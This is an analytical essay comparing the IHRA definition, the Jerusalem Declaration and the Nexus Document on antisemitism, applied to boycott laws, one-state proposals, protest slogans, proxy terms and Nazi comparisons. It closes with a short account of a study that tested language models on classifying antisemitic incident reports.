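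The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in February 2023 (Bernstein, 2024, *Temple Law Review*). About 35 states have passed similar laws, according to JNS, but the Eighth Circuit's ruling binds federal courts in only seven states. A later ruling suggests that other judges may object to the wording of these laws. In February 2026 a federal judge in Texas struck down a state law against companies that boycott the fossil fuel industry. EIN Presswire's *Texas Judge Strikes Down Anti-ESG “Boycott” Law* reports that he found phrases such as "limit commercial relations", which also appears in the Arkansas law, too vague for anyone to know what they prohibit. The Texas law was broader, since it also covered actions intended to "penalize" energy companies, and the judge did not rule on any law about Israel.

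The Eighth Circuit described the purpose of Act 710 as mainly economic and did not decide whether boycotting Israel is antisemitic. It said the legislature worried that companies that refuse to deal with Israel would be commercially weaker and riskier to contract with. Some Jewish organizations defend such laws for a different reason. The Anti-Defamation League, a US group that campaigns against antisemitism, welcomed the Supreme Court's decision and said that BDS seeks to delegitimize Israel.

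### The German parliament and the Munich ruling

The German parliament, by contrast, passed a motion in May 2019 that calls the campaign's "patterns of argument and methods" antisemitic (Deutscher Bundestag, *Der BDS-Bewegung entschlossen entgegentreten*, 2019). According to CAEF's *The German Bundestag Votes Against Antisemitism and BDS*, the two governing parties of the center-right and center-left voted for it, along with the liberals and most Greens, while most of the Left party voted against it and the far-right AfD abstained.

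The motion begins with IHRA's core definition and its statement that Israel, "conceived as a Jewish collectivity", can be a target, but leaves out the next sentence, which protects criticism of Israel. Its reasons for its verdict on BDS are that a boycott covering Israeli goods, artists, scholars and athletes brands Israel's Jewish citizens as a whole, and that "Don't Buy" stickers on Israeli products recall the Nazi slogan "Don't buy from Jews!" It does not use IHRA's double-standards or self-determination examples to explain the verdict.

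Calls to boycott Israel do remind many Jews of the Nazi boycott, especially in Germany, and a campaigner who ignores this is at best careless. Opponents of the motion reply that the Nazis targeted German shopkeepers for being Jewish, whereas BDS targets a state and names conditions for ending its boycott. The argument about branding assumes that a measure against all Israelis is really aimed at the Jews among them, a premise that is also missing from the IHRA text.

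The Bundestag decided not to fund projects that call for a boycott of Israel and asked states and cities to do the same. Munich already had a stricter rule. In December 2017, its council had adopted the IHRA definition for the city's administration and banned events dealing with BDS from municipal rooms. A resident then asked for a room to debate whether this rule restricted free speech, and the city refused him under it. He lost in the first court but won on appeal, according to the city's report on the case, *Gegen jeden Antisemitismus!* (Landeshauptstadt München, 2023). On January 20, 2022, the Federal Administrative Court rejected the city's final appeal.

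The federal judges held that a city violates freedom of opinion if it closes a public facility to an event solely because of its topic. Munich's rule was not neutral, because it disadvantaged opinions about BDS. A city may act when speech threatens to turn into crime or endanger public peace, but the lower court had found no sign that BDS events regularly posed such a threat.

The ruling did not find that BDS is free of antisemitism. The Bavarian appeal court had noted that the German constitution protects even antisemitic opinions until they endanger other rights. *Kommunaler Zulassungsanspruch* (2021), from the VG München, the court that first heard the Munich case, applies the same principle. It states that even if a meeting is clearly antisemitic by objective criteria, that alone does not justify restricting freedom of opinion. Showing that BDS met a definition of antisemitism would therefore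 not have been enough for Munich to win.

The two sides nevertheless drew conclusions about BDS itself. The Central Council of Jews in Germany complained in the European Jewish Congress's *Central Council condemns court ruling on renting premises to BDS* that the court had paid too little attention to the campaign's antisemitic features. The European Legal Support Center's *More and more German courts confirm the right to BDS* (2022) called on German cities and the Bundestag to scrap their resolutions. Munich kept the IHRA definition, but city employees now use it internally to recognize antisemitic incidents, and the city may no longer penalize anyone for an opinion that meets the definition.

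### Government bans on settlement goods

Since 2025 more governments have adopted restrictions on trade in goods from Israeli settlements, which campaigners once asked individual shoppers to boycott. In July 2024 the International Court of Justice advised states to prevent trade that helps maintain Israel's unlawful presence in the occupied territories. Slovenia banned imports from the settlements in August 2025, and Spain followed the next month. In September 2026 twelve countries, including Britain, France, Canada and Ireland, announced trade restrictions on settlement goods.

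The Trump administration treats these restrictions as part of BDS and calls them antisemitic, according to World Israel News' *US warns countries boycotting Israel could face retaliatory sanctions* (2026). In October, Harmeet Dhillon, a senior Justice Department official, warned that countries that boycott Israel could face US sanctions. The charge of antisemitism is hard to support with IHRA's self-determination example, since Britain, France, Canada and Ireland all recognize Israel and continue to trade with it. In *The escalating campaign to isolate Israel economically*, Grobman (2026) raises a practical objection, asking how the restrictions would advance a negotiated peace and how much they would harm Arab workers as well as Israelis.

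World Israel News gives an example of how a rule about origin could affect religious life: a Jewish traveler arriving in Amsterdam with Israeli-made tefillin, the small leather boxes containing scripture that observant Jews wear for weekday morning prayers, might have to show Dutch officials that they did not come from Hebron. The rule would apply equally to a Christian carrying olive oil from a settlement, so it would not discriminate against Jews as Jews under the JDA. Nexus's core definition also covers conditions that discriminate against Jews and significantly impede their participation in religious life, regardless of intent. One customs inspection would hardly meet that standard, but the standard could become relevant if officials regularly stopped Jewish travelers and let others through.

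## The call for a single state of Israelis and Palestinians

Statement 4, "Replace Israel with one democratic state, with equal rights for all between the river and the sea", calls for an end to Israel as a state, whereas Israel could end a boycott by changing its conduct. The new state would cover Israel, the West Bank and Gaza, which lie between the Jordan River and the Mediterranean Sea. The Jerusalem Declaration lists support for such a state as not antisemitic. Under the Nexus Document, such support is also not antisemitic unless the plan denies national rights to Jews and grants them to Palestinians. The IHRA definition does not mention one-state proposals, and its users disagree about whether such proposals deny Jews self-determination.

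People who want a single state can mean very different things by it. The table compares statement 4 with four variants.

| Statement | IHRA definition | Jerusalem Declaration | Nexus Document |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Replace Israel with one democratic state, with equal rights for all between the river and the sea" | Leaves open; many supporters flag | Clears | Clears, unless only Jews lose national rights |
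| One binational state that recognizes a Jewish and a Palestinian community | Leaves open, with a good argument for clearing | Clears | Clears |
| "From the river to the sea, Palestine will be free" | Leaves open; many supporters flag | Leaves open, with a good argument for clearing | Leaves open |
| One state that expels its Jews | Flags | Flags | Flags |
| One Israeli state over the whole territory, without equal rights for Palestinians | Leaves open, as outside its subject | Leaves open, as outside its subject | Leaves open, as outside its subject |

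### Whether self-determination requires a Jewish majority

The relevant IHRA example is denying the Jewish people their right to self-determination. Statement 4 does not call Israel racist, so it does not match the example's only illustration. A reader therefore has to decide whether merging Israel into a larger state denies the right itself. The American Jewish Committee's *The Working Definition of Antisemitism* lists "the denial of Israel's right to exist" among the forms of antisemitism the definition describes. On that reading, the words "Replace Israel" are probably enough to bring Statement 4 under the definition. The committee's view carries some weight because it helped draft the original text, but the definition does not contain the phrase "right to exist".

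In a single state, Jews would lose the clear majority they have in Israel. They would make up roughly half of the population, and less if many Palestinian refugees moved there. About half of the world's 15.7 million Jews are Israelis, and about half of the world's 14.6 million Palestinians live in Israel or the territories it occupies, according to *Posts That Include “From the River to the Sea”* (2024), a ruling by the Oversight Board, which reviews content decisions at Meta, the owner of Facebook. Someone who believes that Jewish self-determination requires a Jewish majority will flag statement 4, while someone who thinks a people can exercise the right within a shared state will want to know what powers Jews would have as a community. Statement 4 does not specify any, because "equal rights for all" refers to the rights of individuals.

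The call for a single state also doesn't specify how that state would come about. If the speaker wants each people to approve it in its own referendum, Jews would exercise self-determination by voting, and it is hard to accuse him of denying them that right. Similarly, under the 1998 peace agreement, Northern Ireland can join the Irish Republic only if a majority of its voters agree. The accusation is much stronger against a speaker who would impose a single state on Israelis who had rejected it.

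Defenders of statement 4 often compare it with the campaign against apartheid, which demanded one person, one vote in an undivided South Africa. Few people now regard that demand as hatred of Afrikaners. If the two cases are similar, the speaker can cite IHRA's protection for criticism like that made of other countries. Israel's supporters reply that South Africa remained the same country under a new constitution, whereas carrying out statement 4 would dissolve a state in which most voters are already Jewish.

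### Guidelines 10 and 12 of the Jerusalem Declaration

Under guideline 12 of *The Jerusalem Declaration on Antisemitism* (JDA), it is not antisemitic to support arrangements that "accord full equality to all inhabitants" of the territory. Its examples are two states, a binational state, a federal state and the "unitary democratic state" that statement 4 proposes. This wording is firmer than that of the JDA's guideline on boycotts, which includes the qualifier "in and of themselves", but the heading above both guidelines still says "on the face of it". When the JDA came out, The Forward's *Leading Jewish scholars say BDS, one-state solution are not antisemitic* called it the most permissive of the mainstream definitions toward attacks on Israel.

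Under guideline 10, however, it is antisemitic to deny the right of Jews in Israel "to exist and flourish, collectively and individually, as Jews". Critics see a contradiction, because many Israeli Jews would say they flourish collectively by having a state. The JDA attaches these rights to the Jewish inhabitants, not to the state. On this reading, guideline 10 protects a population and its communal life, and guideline 12 lets people argue about how that population should be governed.

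This reading removes the contradiction and lets readers apply guideline 10 to specific plans. A single state could drop Israel's flag and anthem and still comply if Jews could run Hebrew schools and religious institutions on the same terms as other groups run theirs. A plan that closed those schools, or banned Jewish political parties but allowed Arab ones, would violate guideline 10 even if its supporters called it democratic.

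Guideline 10 of the Jerusalem Declaration only covers Jews who live in Israel. Israel's Law of Return entitles Jews anywhere in the world to immigrate, and many Jews abroad value it as a refuge in case their own countries turn against them. A one-state plan would not violate guideline 10 by ending this entitlement.

The fullest critique comes from RIAS, a German federation of centers that record antisemitic incidents using an adapted version of the IHRA definition. Kinzel and Poensgen (2024), in *Zur Jerusalem Declaration on Antisemitism (JDA)*, accept that guideline 10 covers discrimination against Jews in Israel. They object that it omits the demand to abolish Israel because it is a Jewish state, which they consider one of the two gaps that make the JDA unusable. They note that guideline 11 treats support for the Palestinians' "political, national, civil and human rights" as not antisemitic,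 while guideline 10 does not mention national rights for Jews. They conclude that the word "collectively" in guideline 10 does not include Jewish national self-determination.

Kinzel and Poensgen are right about what the JDA flags. But the difference in wording is a less serious problem than it seems, because guideline 11 only lists something that people may support without being antisemitic. It does not say that Jews lack national rights, and guideline 12 also allows for two states. Kinzel and Poensgen also worked from the JDA's official German translation, in which guideline 10 protects a right "to live" according to the principle of equality. The English text is stronger because it protects a right to "flourish", and to do so "as Jews".

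Kinzel and Poensgen add that researchers largely agree that rejecting a Jewish state is antisemitic. One book they cite is by Thomas Haury and Klaus Holz, who signed the JDA. The JDA's coordinators include the directors of antisemitism research centers in Berlin and London, so the agreement is less general than the paper suggests.

In *Accommodating the New Antisemitism* (2021), Cary Nelson, an American literary scholar who writes about antisemitism at universities, criticizes guideline 12 of the Jerusalem Declaration (JDA). He argues that the JDA denies Jewish self-determination "under the cover of offering multiple options". His argument assumes that treating a proposal as not antisemitic amounts to promoting it, but the scholars who signed the JDA disagree about whether there should be one state or two.

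### Equal citizens without national rights

Item 8 of the Nexus Project's first list flags a political solution only if it denies that Jews are a people and thereby deprives them, "because they are Jews", of self-determination or of safety and full rights. A good test of this wording is a state that gives everyone equal citizenship but grants no people national rights. Its constitution might resemble France's, which recognizes citizens but not ethnic communities.

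Jews in such a state could still call themselves a people, teach their children that they are one and found organizations on that basis. The constitution would not deny that they are a people, but it would give that status no legal effect. Palestinians would be in the same position, so Jews would not lose anything "because they are Jews". The proposal therefore passes item 8. A critic can object that Jews would give up a state they have, while Palestinians would give up one they only hope for. That is a reason to think the proposal unfair, but it does not show that its supporters are acting against Jews as Jews.

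The Nexus Task Force's *A Campus Guide To Identifying Antisemitism In A Time Of Perplexity* (2024) applies the Nexus approach to common protest slogans and is slightly stricter. Under the guide, the phrase "From the River to the Sea" is not antisemitic if the speaker wants a state, or states, that would give Jews and Palestinians equal individual rights and also recognize "their collective rights". The French-style republic does not clearly recognize collective rights, but the guide does not label it antisemitic, because the guide applies the term "antisemitic vision" to eliminating Jews or giving them second-class status.

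A Los Angeles Times opinion article about the guide (2024) omits the condition about collective rights and says that a single state with equal rights for all citizens is acceptable. That summary is closer to item 8 than to the guide's wording. The task force describes the guide as an aid to thought, not an authoritative code, so item 8 is the better basis for judging statement 4.

The Nexus Task Force considers anti-Zionism antisemitic if it denies Jews self-determination "while affording the same right for Palestinians". A proposal for equal votes in a state that defines itself as Arab could fit this description, because only one of the state's two peoples would share its national character. Statement 4 avoids this problem because it gives the new state no national character, but if its speaker called the state "Arab Palestine", a listener would have reason to ask what he meant.

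### When equality exists only on paper

A constitutional guarantee of equality may not be honored in practice. In an article attacking the campus guide, Nelson writes that anti-Zionists assure Jews of a happy life as equal citizens in a state with an Arab majority, and asks, "Any takers?" He finds the assurance hard to believe from protesters who kept "Zionists" out of university buildings. People who share his fear also point out that most Jewish communities in the Arab world disappeared in the decades after 1948 through persecution, expulsion and emigration, and that Lebanon had fifteen years of civil war despite an agreement dividing power among its religious communities. Many Israelis see the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023, as evidence of what could happen to them without their own army.

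These fears do not show that supporters of a single state are hostile to Jews, because a person can want Jews to be safe and be wrong about what would protect them. The Nexus Task Force similarly distinguishes antisemitic speech from speech that is dangerous but "not directed against Jews per se". Supporters also dispute the prediction, arguing that Israelis are not safe now, that equal rights would remove a major cause of the violence, and that many white South Africans also expected majority rule to end in a massacre. A speaker who supports a single state while admitting that Jews would probably be killed or driven out cannot use this defense.

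Nelson replies that the task force promises to consider impact as well as intent and then ignores both. StandWithUs makes a milder complaint, that Nexus puts intent first. Nelson's objection has some force against Nexus in particular, because its item 6 already takes recklessness about violence into account. Nexus could have included a similar rule for political solutions that recklessly endanger Jews.

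An early draft, *Nexus White Paper* (Back, Beller and colleagues, 2020), came closer to doing so. It listed "denying Jews the right to physical safety" as a separate ground, so a plan could be antisemitic for that reason even if it recognized Jews as a people. Under the current item 8, a denial of safety counts only if the plan also denies that Jews are a people. Even under the draft, a critic would have to show that a plan denied the right to safety. A plan that promised protection but seemed unlikely to provide it would still be a borderline case.

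### A binational state and a state without Jews

A binational state's constitution would recognize both peoples and divide power between them. Similarly, Belgium's language communities control their own schools, and its constitution requires equal numbers of French-speaking and Dutch-speaking ministers in the federal cabinet. The JDA names the binational option, and this arrangement satisfies the Nexus campus guide because it recognizes collective rights.

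A binational state is the easiest one-state proposal to reconcile with the IHRA definition, since Jews would keep institutions of self-government. Some early Zionists, including the philosopher Martin Buber and Judah Magnes, the first head of the Hebrew University, campaigned for a binational Palestine before 1948 and saw it as a way to build a Jewish national home. A supporter of the IHRA definition can answer that they proposed this before there was a Jewish state.

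A plan to expel the Jews is antisemitic under all three definitions. Under the IHRA definition, it calls for harming Jews and denies them self-determination, and under the Jerusalem Declaration it violates guideline 10. Item 8 of Nexus, read literally, might not cover someone who calls Jews a people while expelling them, but the core definition covers hostile behavior toward Jews because they are Jews. The campus guide more directly treats the removal of Jewish people from Israel as antisemitic.

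Proposals to remove only some Jews need closer reading. The Palestine Liberation Organization's charter of 1968 would have counted as Palestinians only those Jews who had normally lived in Palestine before "the Zionist invasion". Most Israeli Jews would have had no right to stay, so the charter still amounts to a call for expulsion even though it accepted some Jewish residents. By contrast, a plan to evacuate West Bank settlements under a peace agreement applies to people because of where they live, and they could move to Israel. Israel removed about 8,000 settlers from Gaza in 2005.

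### "From the river to the sea, Palestine will be free"

The slogan "from the river to the sea" shares some words with statement 4, but it doesn't mention equality, democracy or what would happen to Jews. Some people who chant it want one state with equal rights, and others want two states or an end to the occupation. Hamas adopted the phrase in its 2017 charter. The slogan's supporters say it is older than Hamas and expresses a hope for freedom throughout the land where Palestinians live. Many Jews hear it as a demand that Israel disappear, and since October 7 some have heard it as approval of the killings.

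Under the JDA, a speaker who means freedom for Palestinians can rely on guideline 11, but one who means a land without Jews violates guideline 10. Under the Nexus campus guide, the verdict also depends on the future the speaker has in mind. Nelson complains that the guide analyzes only the first half of the slogan, about the river and the sea, and leaves out the claim that Palestine will be free. To him, a crowd chanting the whole slogan sounds like it is calling for a land without Jews. The second half does matter, as he says, but it does not settle the meaning, because the disagreement is largely about what a free Palestine would be.

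Kinzel and Poensgen criticize the JDA for putting "between the river and the sea" in quotation marks, which they read as a possible allusion to the slogan. They call the slogan an implicit threat to all Israelis who want to remain Israelis, and say that a definition of antisemitism should not echo it, given its effect on Jews. They concede in a footnote that people in Israel also use the phrase without alluding to the slogan. Their point about safety is separate from Nelson's prediction, because it concerns the slogan and they do not discuss how a Jewish minority would fare under an equal constitution.

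Meta's Oversight Board ruled on three uses of the slogan in September 2024. Facebook users had published all three in November 2023:

- A comment on a video combined the hashtag "FromTheRiverToTheSea" with "#DefundIsrael" and hearts in the colors of the Palestinian flag. It had about 3,000 views.
- An image showed watermelon slices, a symbol of solidarity with Palestinians, arranged to spell the phrase, together with "Palestine will be free". It had about eight million views, and 937 users reported it.
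- A page reshared a Canadian community organization's statement, which condemned "Zionist Israeli occupiers" and expressed solidarity with Palestinian Muslims, Christians and anti-Zionist Jews. It had fewer than 1,000 views.

Meta left the posts up, and users who had reported them appealed. The Oversight Board upheld all three decisions. It found no threat, no call to exclude Jews or Israelis, and no praise of Hamas, so the posts did not break Meta's rules on hate speech, incitement or dangerous organizations. The Board assessed the risk of harm by considering the context, speaker, intent, content, reach and likelihood of violence. The watermelon image had a huge audience, but the Board did not treat reach as a reason for removal when the risk of harm was unclear.

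The members disagreed about the slogan on its own. The majority held that it has no single meaning and that Hamas's use of it does not make it inherently hateful. They opposed banning the slogan, removing posts by default for containing it, or using it to trigger a review, because any of these would suppress legitimate political speech. If a post combined the slogan with a call for violence, Meta could remove the post for that call.

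A minority wanted Meta to presume that the phrase glorifies Hamas unless there are clear signs to the contrary. These members argued that October 7 had changed its meaning, and that the phrase, as a terrorist group's program, could no longer be treated as ambiguous. But they agreed that all three posts contained clear enough signs. This is surprising for the watermelon image, which had no caption and little content apart from the slogan. If a watermelon is enough to rebut the presumption, the minority's rule would remove fewer posts than it first appears, and would mainly affect people who post the words alone.

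The evidence about how people use the phrase is incomplete. Researchers working for the Board counted 82,082 English uses on Facebook in roughly six months after October 7, up from 1,400 in the six months before. They found no posts that explicitly called for the death of Jews or supported the Hamas attack. But their tool excluded posts Meta had already removed, where such examples would most likely be.

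Meta's hate speech policy protects people more than states or institutions, so the Board could clear the posts without deciding the question that the IHRA definition raises, whether wanting Israel to disappear is antisemitic. In April 2024, the US House of Representatives voted 377 to 44 to condemn the slogan as "an antisemitic call to arms". Germany's interior ministry banned it in November 2023 as a Hamas slogan, and Meta told the Board that it had restricted some content there at the authorities' request.

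### One Israeli state without equal rights

A similar phrase appears in the 1977 platform of Likud, the Israeli party led by Benjamin Netanyahu: "Between the Sea and the Jordan there will only be Israeli sovereignty." That sentence rules out a Palestinian state but does not specify what rights Palestinians would have under Israeli rule. A speaker who added that Palestinians should never have the vote would be denying them both self-determination and equal citizenship.

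None of the three texts treats this proposal as antisemitic, because they define hostility to Jews and the people it harms are Palestinians. Guideline 12 of the JDA does not clear the plan, since it covers only arrangements that give everyone full equality, but that alone does not make the plan antisemitic. One likely argument for the plan, that Arabs are violent by nature and cannot be trusted with a vote, would be racist under the JDA's guideline 1, which applies to sweeping negative generalizations about any population. Nexus protects the plan's critics. Back and colleagues say that it is not antisemitic in itself to criticize forms of Zionism that reject every credible means of upholding Palestinian democratic rights.

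A university that relies on the IHRA definition alone could therefore investigate a student who wants one state with equal rights, but the definition would give it no basis for investigating a student who wants Israel to rule Palestinians permanently without letting them vote. Supporters of the definition reply that a definition of antisemitism need not cover every form of prejudice, and that the university's general rules against discrimination protect Palestinians. Those rules rarely list political statements about Palestinians as examples of prejudice, so a Palestinian student would have to argue from general principles, whereas a Jewish student could cite one of the IHRA examples.

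## Blaming Jews for Israel, "Zionist" as a proxy term, and comparisons with the Nazis

The definitions differ on the four test statements because those statements are about a state. They differ much less on speakers who blame, suspect or exclude people for being Jewish. The three statements below are antisemitic under all three definitions, though each definition covers at least one of them only by implication.

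| Statement | IHRA definition | Jerusalem Declaration | Nexus Document |
|---|---|---|---|
| "British Jews must answer for what Israel does" | Flags: example on collective responsibility | Flags: guideline 7 | Flags: item 3, on culpability |
| "Zionists control the media and the banks" | Flags by implication: examples on Jewish power and on classic antisemitic images | Flags by implication: guidelines 2 and 4 | Flags: item 3, on myths about Zionism |
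| "You may join our society if you first denounce Israel, since you are Jewish" | Flags by implication: closing sentence on discrimination | Flags: guideline 8 | Flags by implication: core definition |

### Collective blame and suspicion

The first statement falls under the same clauses as a boycott of shops chosen because their owners are Jewish. These are the last example in the IHRA text, guideline 7 of *The Jerusalem Declaration on Antisemitism* (JDA) and item 3 of the Nexus Project's first list. Item 4 of that list is also about collective guilt, but only in "symbols and images", so it would cover a cartoon making the claim but not the sentence on its own.

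If a British Jewish organization has defended Israel in public, a speaker can criticize it for what it said. The Nexus Task Force's campus guide accepts nonviolent protest against bodies that lobby for the Israeli government, but treats targeting a Jewish institution as antisemitic if protesters only assume that it supports Israel.

Where a slogan appears can turn it into collective blame. The Antisemitism Policy Trust's *A Guide to the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance Working Definition of Antisemitism* (2020) lists a 2014 incident in which someone painted "Free Gaza" on the outside of a synagogue in Brighton and Hove. Painting those words on a synagogue implies that its worshippers are responsible for what happens in Gaza, whereas on a railway bridge they would be an ordinary protest.

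The guide also includes a less obvious case from after the 2015 attack on a kosher supermarket in Paris. A Jewish woman told a BBC reporter that she feared antisemitism in Europe, and he replied that Palestinians "suffer hugely at Jewish hands as well". The Trust calls this antisemitic because she had no connection with Israel. The reporter did not say that she was to blame, but his choice of "Jewish" over "Israeli" supports the Trust's reading. Back and colleagues cite a survey by Britain's Institute for Jewish Policy Research in which almost 80% of respondents said that non-Jews had at least occasionally made them feel blamed for Israel's actions purely because they were Jewish.

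All three texts also cover the accusation that Jews are more loyal to Israel than to their own countries. One of the Trust's examples is an article that asked whether Matthew Gould, a Jewish British ambassador to Israel, could "ever be truly objective". The JDA's guideline 9 applies when someone assumes that people are more loyal to Israel "simply because they are Jews", which leaves room to question an official of any background about something he has done.

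### When "Zionist" means "Jew"

A proxy term is a word a speaker uses to mean Jews while appearing to mean something else. Neither the IHRA definition nor the JDA lists "Zionist" as one. IHRA's example about control of the media and the economy concerns "Jews as such", and its example about classic antisemitic images concerns "Israel or Israelis". Zionists need not be Jewish or Israeli, since millions are evangelical Christians. A reader therefore has to infer that the speaker means Jews before flagging "Zionists control the media and the banks" as antisemitic.

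The claim that Zionists control the media, government or finance repeats an old myth about Jews with "Zionists" in place of "Jews", so it is easy to infer that Jews are meant. The Antisemitism Policy Trust applies the IHRA example about classic images to such claims. The European Commission's *Handbook for the practical use of the IHRA Working Definition of Antisemitism* (2021) likewise applies it to "the Zionists". Under the JDA, guideline 2 describes the myth and guideline 4 covers coded versions of it.

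Nexus covers the statement more directly. Its item on antisemitic myths names Zionism as well as Israel, so a reader does not have to prove whom the speaker meant. Back and colleagues illustrate the item with a broadcast by Iran's Press TV, which described Benjamin Netanyahu as holding the strings of "puppets around the world", including the press and key leaders. Although the broadcast named one Israeli politician, it used the much older image of a hidden Jewish puppeteer.

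The Nexus Task Force considers "Zionist" more likely to be accurate than antisemitic when it refers to someone who supports Israel's existence. One way to tell the difference is to ask whether the claim has anything to do with Zionism. "Zionist groups lobbied ministers against an arms embargo" describes a political activity that a journalist could check. Owning banks has no connection with supporting Israel, so "Zionist" in the test statement merely replaces "Jews".

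Claims that exaggerate real lobbying are harder to judge. The claim that Zionist lobbyists choose Britain's prime ministers, for example, is based on a real activity but comes close to the conspiracy myth. The JDA's guideline 4 applies to "grossly exaggerating" Israel's influence, which implies that a milder exaggeration may be only a mistake.

The short form "Zio" is usually an insult. In 2016 the human rights lawyer Shami Chakrabarti led an inquiry into antisemitism in Britain's Labour Party and recommended that the party stop tolerating the word, according to the World Jewish Congress' *UK opposition leader sparks new criticism at presentation of anti-Semitism report* (2016). Meta has a separate rule on attacks against "Zionists".

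### Loyalty tests

The third statement, "You may join our society if you first denounce Israel, since you are Jewish", closely matches the JDA's guideline 8, which is about public condemnation. The guideline would not strictly apply if the society accepted a private denunciation, but the JDA's core definition still would, because the society would be setting a condition for Jews that other applicants do not face.

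IHRA has no example about loyalty tests. The best basis for flagging one is a sentence after the examples, which defines antisemitic discrimination as "the denial to Jews of opportunities or services available to others". The European Commission's handbook instead classifies the Spanish festival that dropped the singer Matisyahu in 2015 under double standards, although the festival was requiring something of a singer, not of Israel. The handbook adds that no other artist had to condemn a country's policies to perform. If so, the festival singled him out, which strengthens the case for applying guideline 8.

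The Nexus Document does not mention loyalty tests either, but its core definition covers discriminatory conditions. The campus guide explicitly describes it as antisemitic to require people, because they are Jewish, to pledge that Israel is an "apartheid state" before they may take part in an activity.

Now suppose the society requires every applicant to denounce Israel. Guideline 8 no longer applies, because the society is not asking Jews "because they are Jewish". The rule would still exclude a larger share of Jews than of most other groups, because Jews are more likely to support Israel. Nexus offers the strongest grounds for objecting, because its core definition can cover such an effect regardless of intent. The society could answer that it excludes people for their politics, as many campaigning groups do.

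Nexus item 3 also includes denigrating Jews, or denying that they are really Jewish, because their view of Israel is "too critical or too favorable". Back and colleagues give the example of David Friedman, later US ambassador to Israel, who called supporters of J Street, a liberal pro-Israel group, "worse than Kapos". Kapos were concentration camp prisoners whom the SS put in charge of other prisoners. IHRA's example about Nazi comparisons covers only comparisons with Israeli policy, so it does not cover this insult.

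### "Israel treats Gaza as the Nazis treated the Warsaw ghetto"

The three texts begin to differ when a speaker compares Israel with Nazi Germany. In November 1940 the Germans sealed more than 400,000 Jews inside the Warsaw ghetto, where tens of thousands died of hunger and disease. In the summer of 1942 they deported most of the survivors to the Treblinka death camp and murdered them. A speaker who mentions the ghetto may mean the confinement, the killing or both.

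The IHRA definition lists "Drawing comparisons of contemporary Israeli policy to that of the Nazis" as an example of what could be antisemitic, depending on context. The definition's supporters differ over how much context matters. The Antisemitism Policy Trust writes that using Nazism to describe Israel "is antisemitic", while an article in The Algemeiner defending the definition says only that such comparisons can sometimes be antisemitic.

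Guideline 13 of the JDA permits comparing Israel with other historical cases, including settler-colonialism and apartheid. It does not name Nazism, but the word "including" shows that the list is incomplete, so the guideline implicitly permits comparisons with Nazi Germany too. *Yet Another Attempt to Sanitize Anti-Zionism*, a critique of the JDA in The Algemeiner, draws the same conclusion but wrongly suggests that the declaration expressly permits comparisons with the murder of six million Jews. Guideline 4, on portraying Israel as the ultimate evil, limits the implicit permission, since many people see the Nazis as the ultimate evil.

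The Nexus Document protects harsh criticism of Israel but does not mention the Nazis, so it leaves open whether comparing Israel to them is antisemitic. The campus guide is more cautious. One of its screening questions for antisemitic tropes is whether a statement uses Holocaust imagery, such as a swastika, to condemn Israel.

People who consider the Nazi comparison antisemitic in itself argue that speakers choose it because Israel is Jewish. The Antisemitism Policy Trust says that speakers deliberately use the Holocaust's Jewish character to provoke and upset, and that critics mostly do not compare other states with the Nazis. The second claim is weaker than the first, because politicians and protesters have likened Saddam Hussein, Vladimir Putin and many others to Hitler, though those comparisons do not use the murder of a people's own relatives against them.

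The European Commission's handbook, which the German federation RIAS wrote, also calls the comparison with the Nazis "perpetrator-victim reversal", because it turns the Holocaust's victims into its perpetrators. The handbook traces the comparison partly to Soviet propaganda, and says the comparison is meant to suggest that Israel or Jews "must be stopped by force, just as were the Nazis". The origin of an argument does not show why a particular person uses it today. The objection about force is stronger, since the Allies did not negotiate with Hitler, but a person can invoke the Nazis as a warning without wanting a war.

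Opponents of the IHRA example point out that some people who have made such comparisons were victims of the Nazis. The Battleground's *The EU Handbook for Fighting Antisemitism* (2021) names the poet Erich Fried, who lamented that the persecuted had become persecutors, and Hajo Meyer, an Auschwitz survivor who compared the Israeli occupation with Nazi policies of the 1930s. It also names Yair Golan, a former deputy chief of staff of the Israeli army, who saw parallels between trends in Israeli society and 1930s Germany. According to the article, such comparisons express a sense of historical irony and tragedy, not a wish to see Israel stopped by force. These cases show that the comparison can have other motives, but not that those motives are typical. Golan's remark might also fall outside the IHRA example because it concerned Israeli society, not policy.

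A comparison can also identify differences. In December 2023 the journalist Masha Gessen, who is Jewish, compared Gaza with a Nazi-era ghetto in *The New Yorker*. WPR's *Despite backlash, Masha Gessen says comparing Gaza to a Nazi-era ghetto* reports that Gessen accepted that the Nazis' excuse for ghettos, protecting non-Jews from disease, "had no basis in reality", whereas Israel's security argument arose from real and repeated violence. For Gessen, the similarity was that both claims let an occupying power isolate and impoverish a whole population to protect its own. Israel's defenders answer that the ghetto was a stage in a plan to murder every Jew in Europe, and that a comparison without this fact omits what made the ghetto a Nazi policy. This is a strong objection to the comparison's accuracy, but whether a claim is accurate and whether it is antisemitic are separate questions, as the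 Nexus Task Force says of the apartheid and genocide charges.

Gessen was about to receive the Hannah Arendt Prize in Bremen when the essay appeared, and the city's government cancelled the ceremony. The Heinrich Böll Foundation (2023), which helps to fund the prize, withdrew from the event but said it was not distancing itself from Gessen or taking back the award. According to JTA, the foundation later said it "fully" rejected the ghetto comparison, so its response shows that an institution can condemn a comparison without punishing the person who made it.

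Chakrabarti's report took a similar approach, advising Labour Party members to "resist" Hitler, Nazi and Holocaust comparisons in debates about Israel and the Palestinians. She reasoned, as quoted by the World Jewish Congress, that it is not enough for members to stay narrowly on the right side of a line if their remarks make others feel threatened or excluded. Her advice applies whether or not the comparison is antisemitic.

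Whether a comparison with the Nazis is antisemitic can also depend on its audience. In 2014 several British synagogues received leaflets saying that "Israeli – Nazis" had turned Gaza into "a modern Auschwitz". Sending them to synagogues held British Jews responsible for Israel's actions, which all three definitions treat as antisemitic.

### Testing language models on the shared ground

Researchers can use the overlap between definitions to study antisemitism without choosing one. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Antisemitic Incident Classification* (July 2026), Halevy, Mendelsohn and colleagues tested whether models could sort incident reports into types. They kept only types that they judged antisemitic under both the IHRA definition and the JDA, such as physical assault and the use of historical tropes. They left out entries labeled solely as denial of Jewish self-determination,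 demonization of Israel or BDS activity.

The first dataset had 4,410 reports of campus incidents from the AMCHA Initiative, a US group that tracks antisemitism at universities. The second had 4,522 reports that the Anti-Defamation League (ADL) collected from across the United States. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's much smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Both models date from 2024, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

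The overlap is smaller than the selection makes it appear. The researchers' category for suppressing speech includes attempts to disrupt speakers at "Jewish or pro-Israel events", and more than a quarter of the AMCHA reports are in that category. Under the JDA, heckling an Israeli minister is antisemitic only if the hecklers are targeting Jews as Jews.

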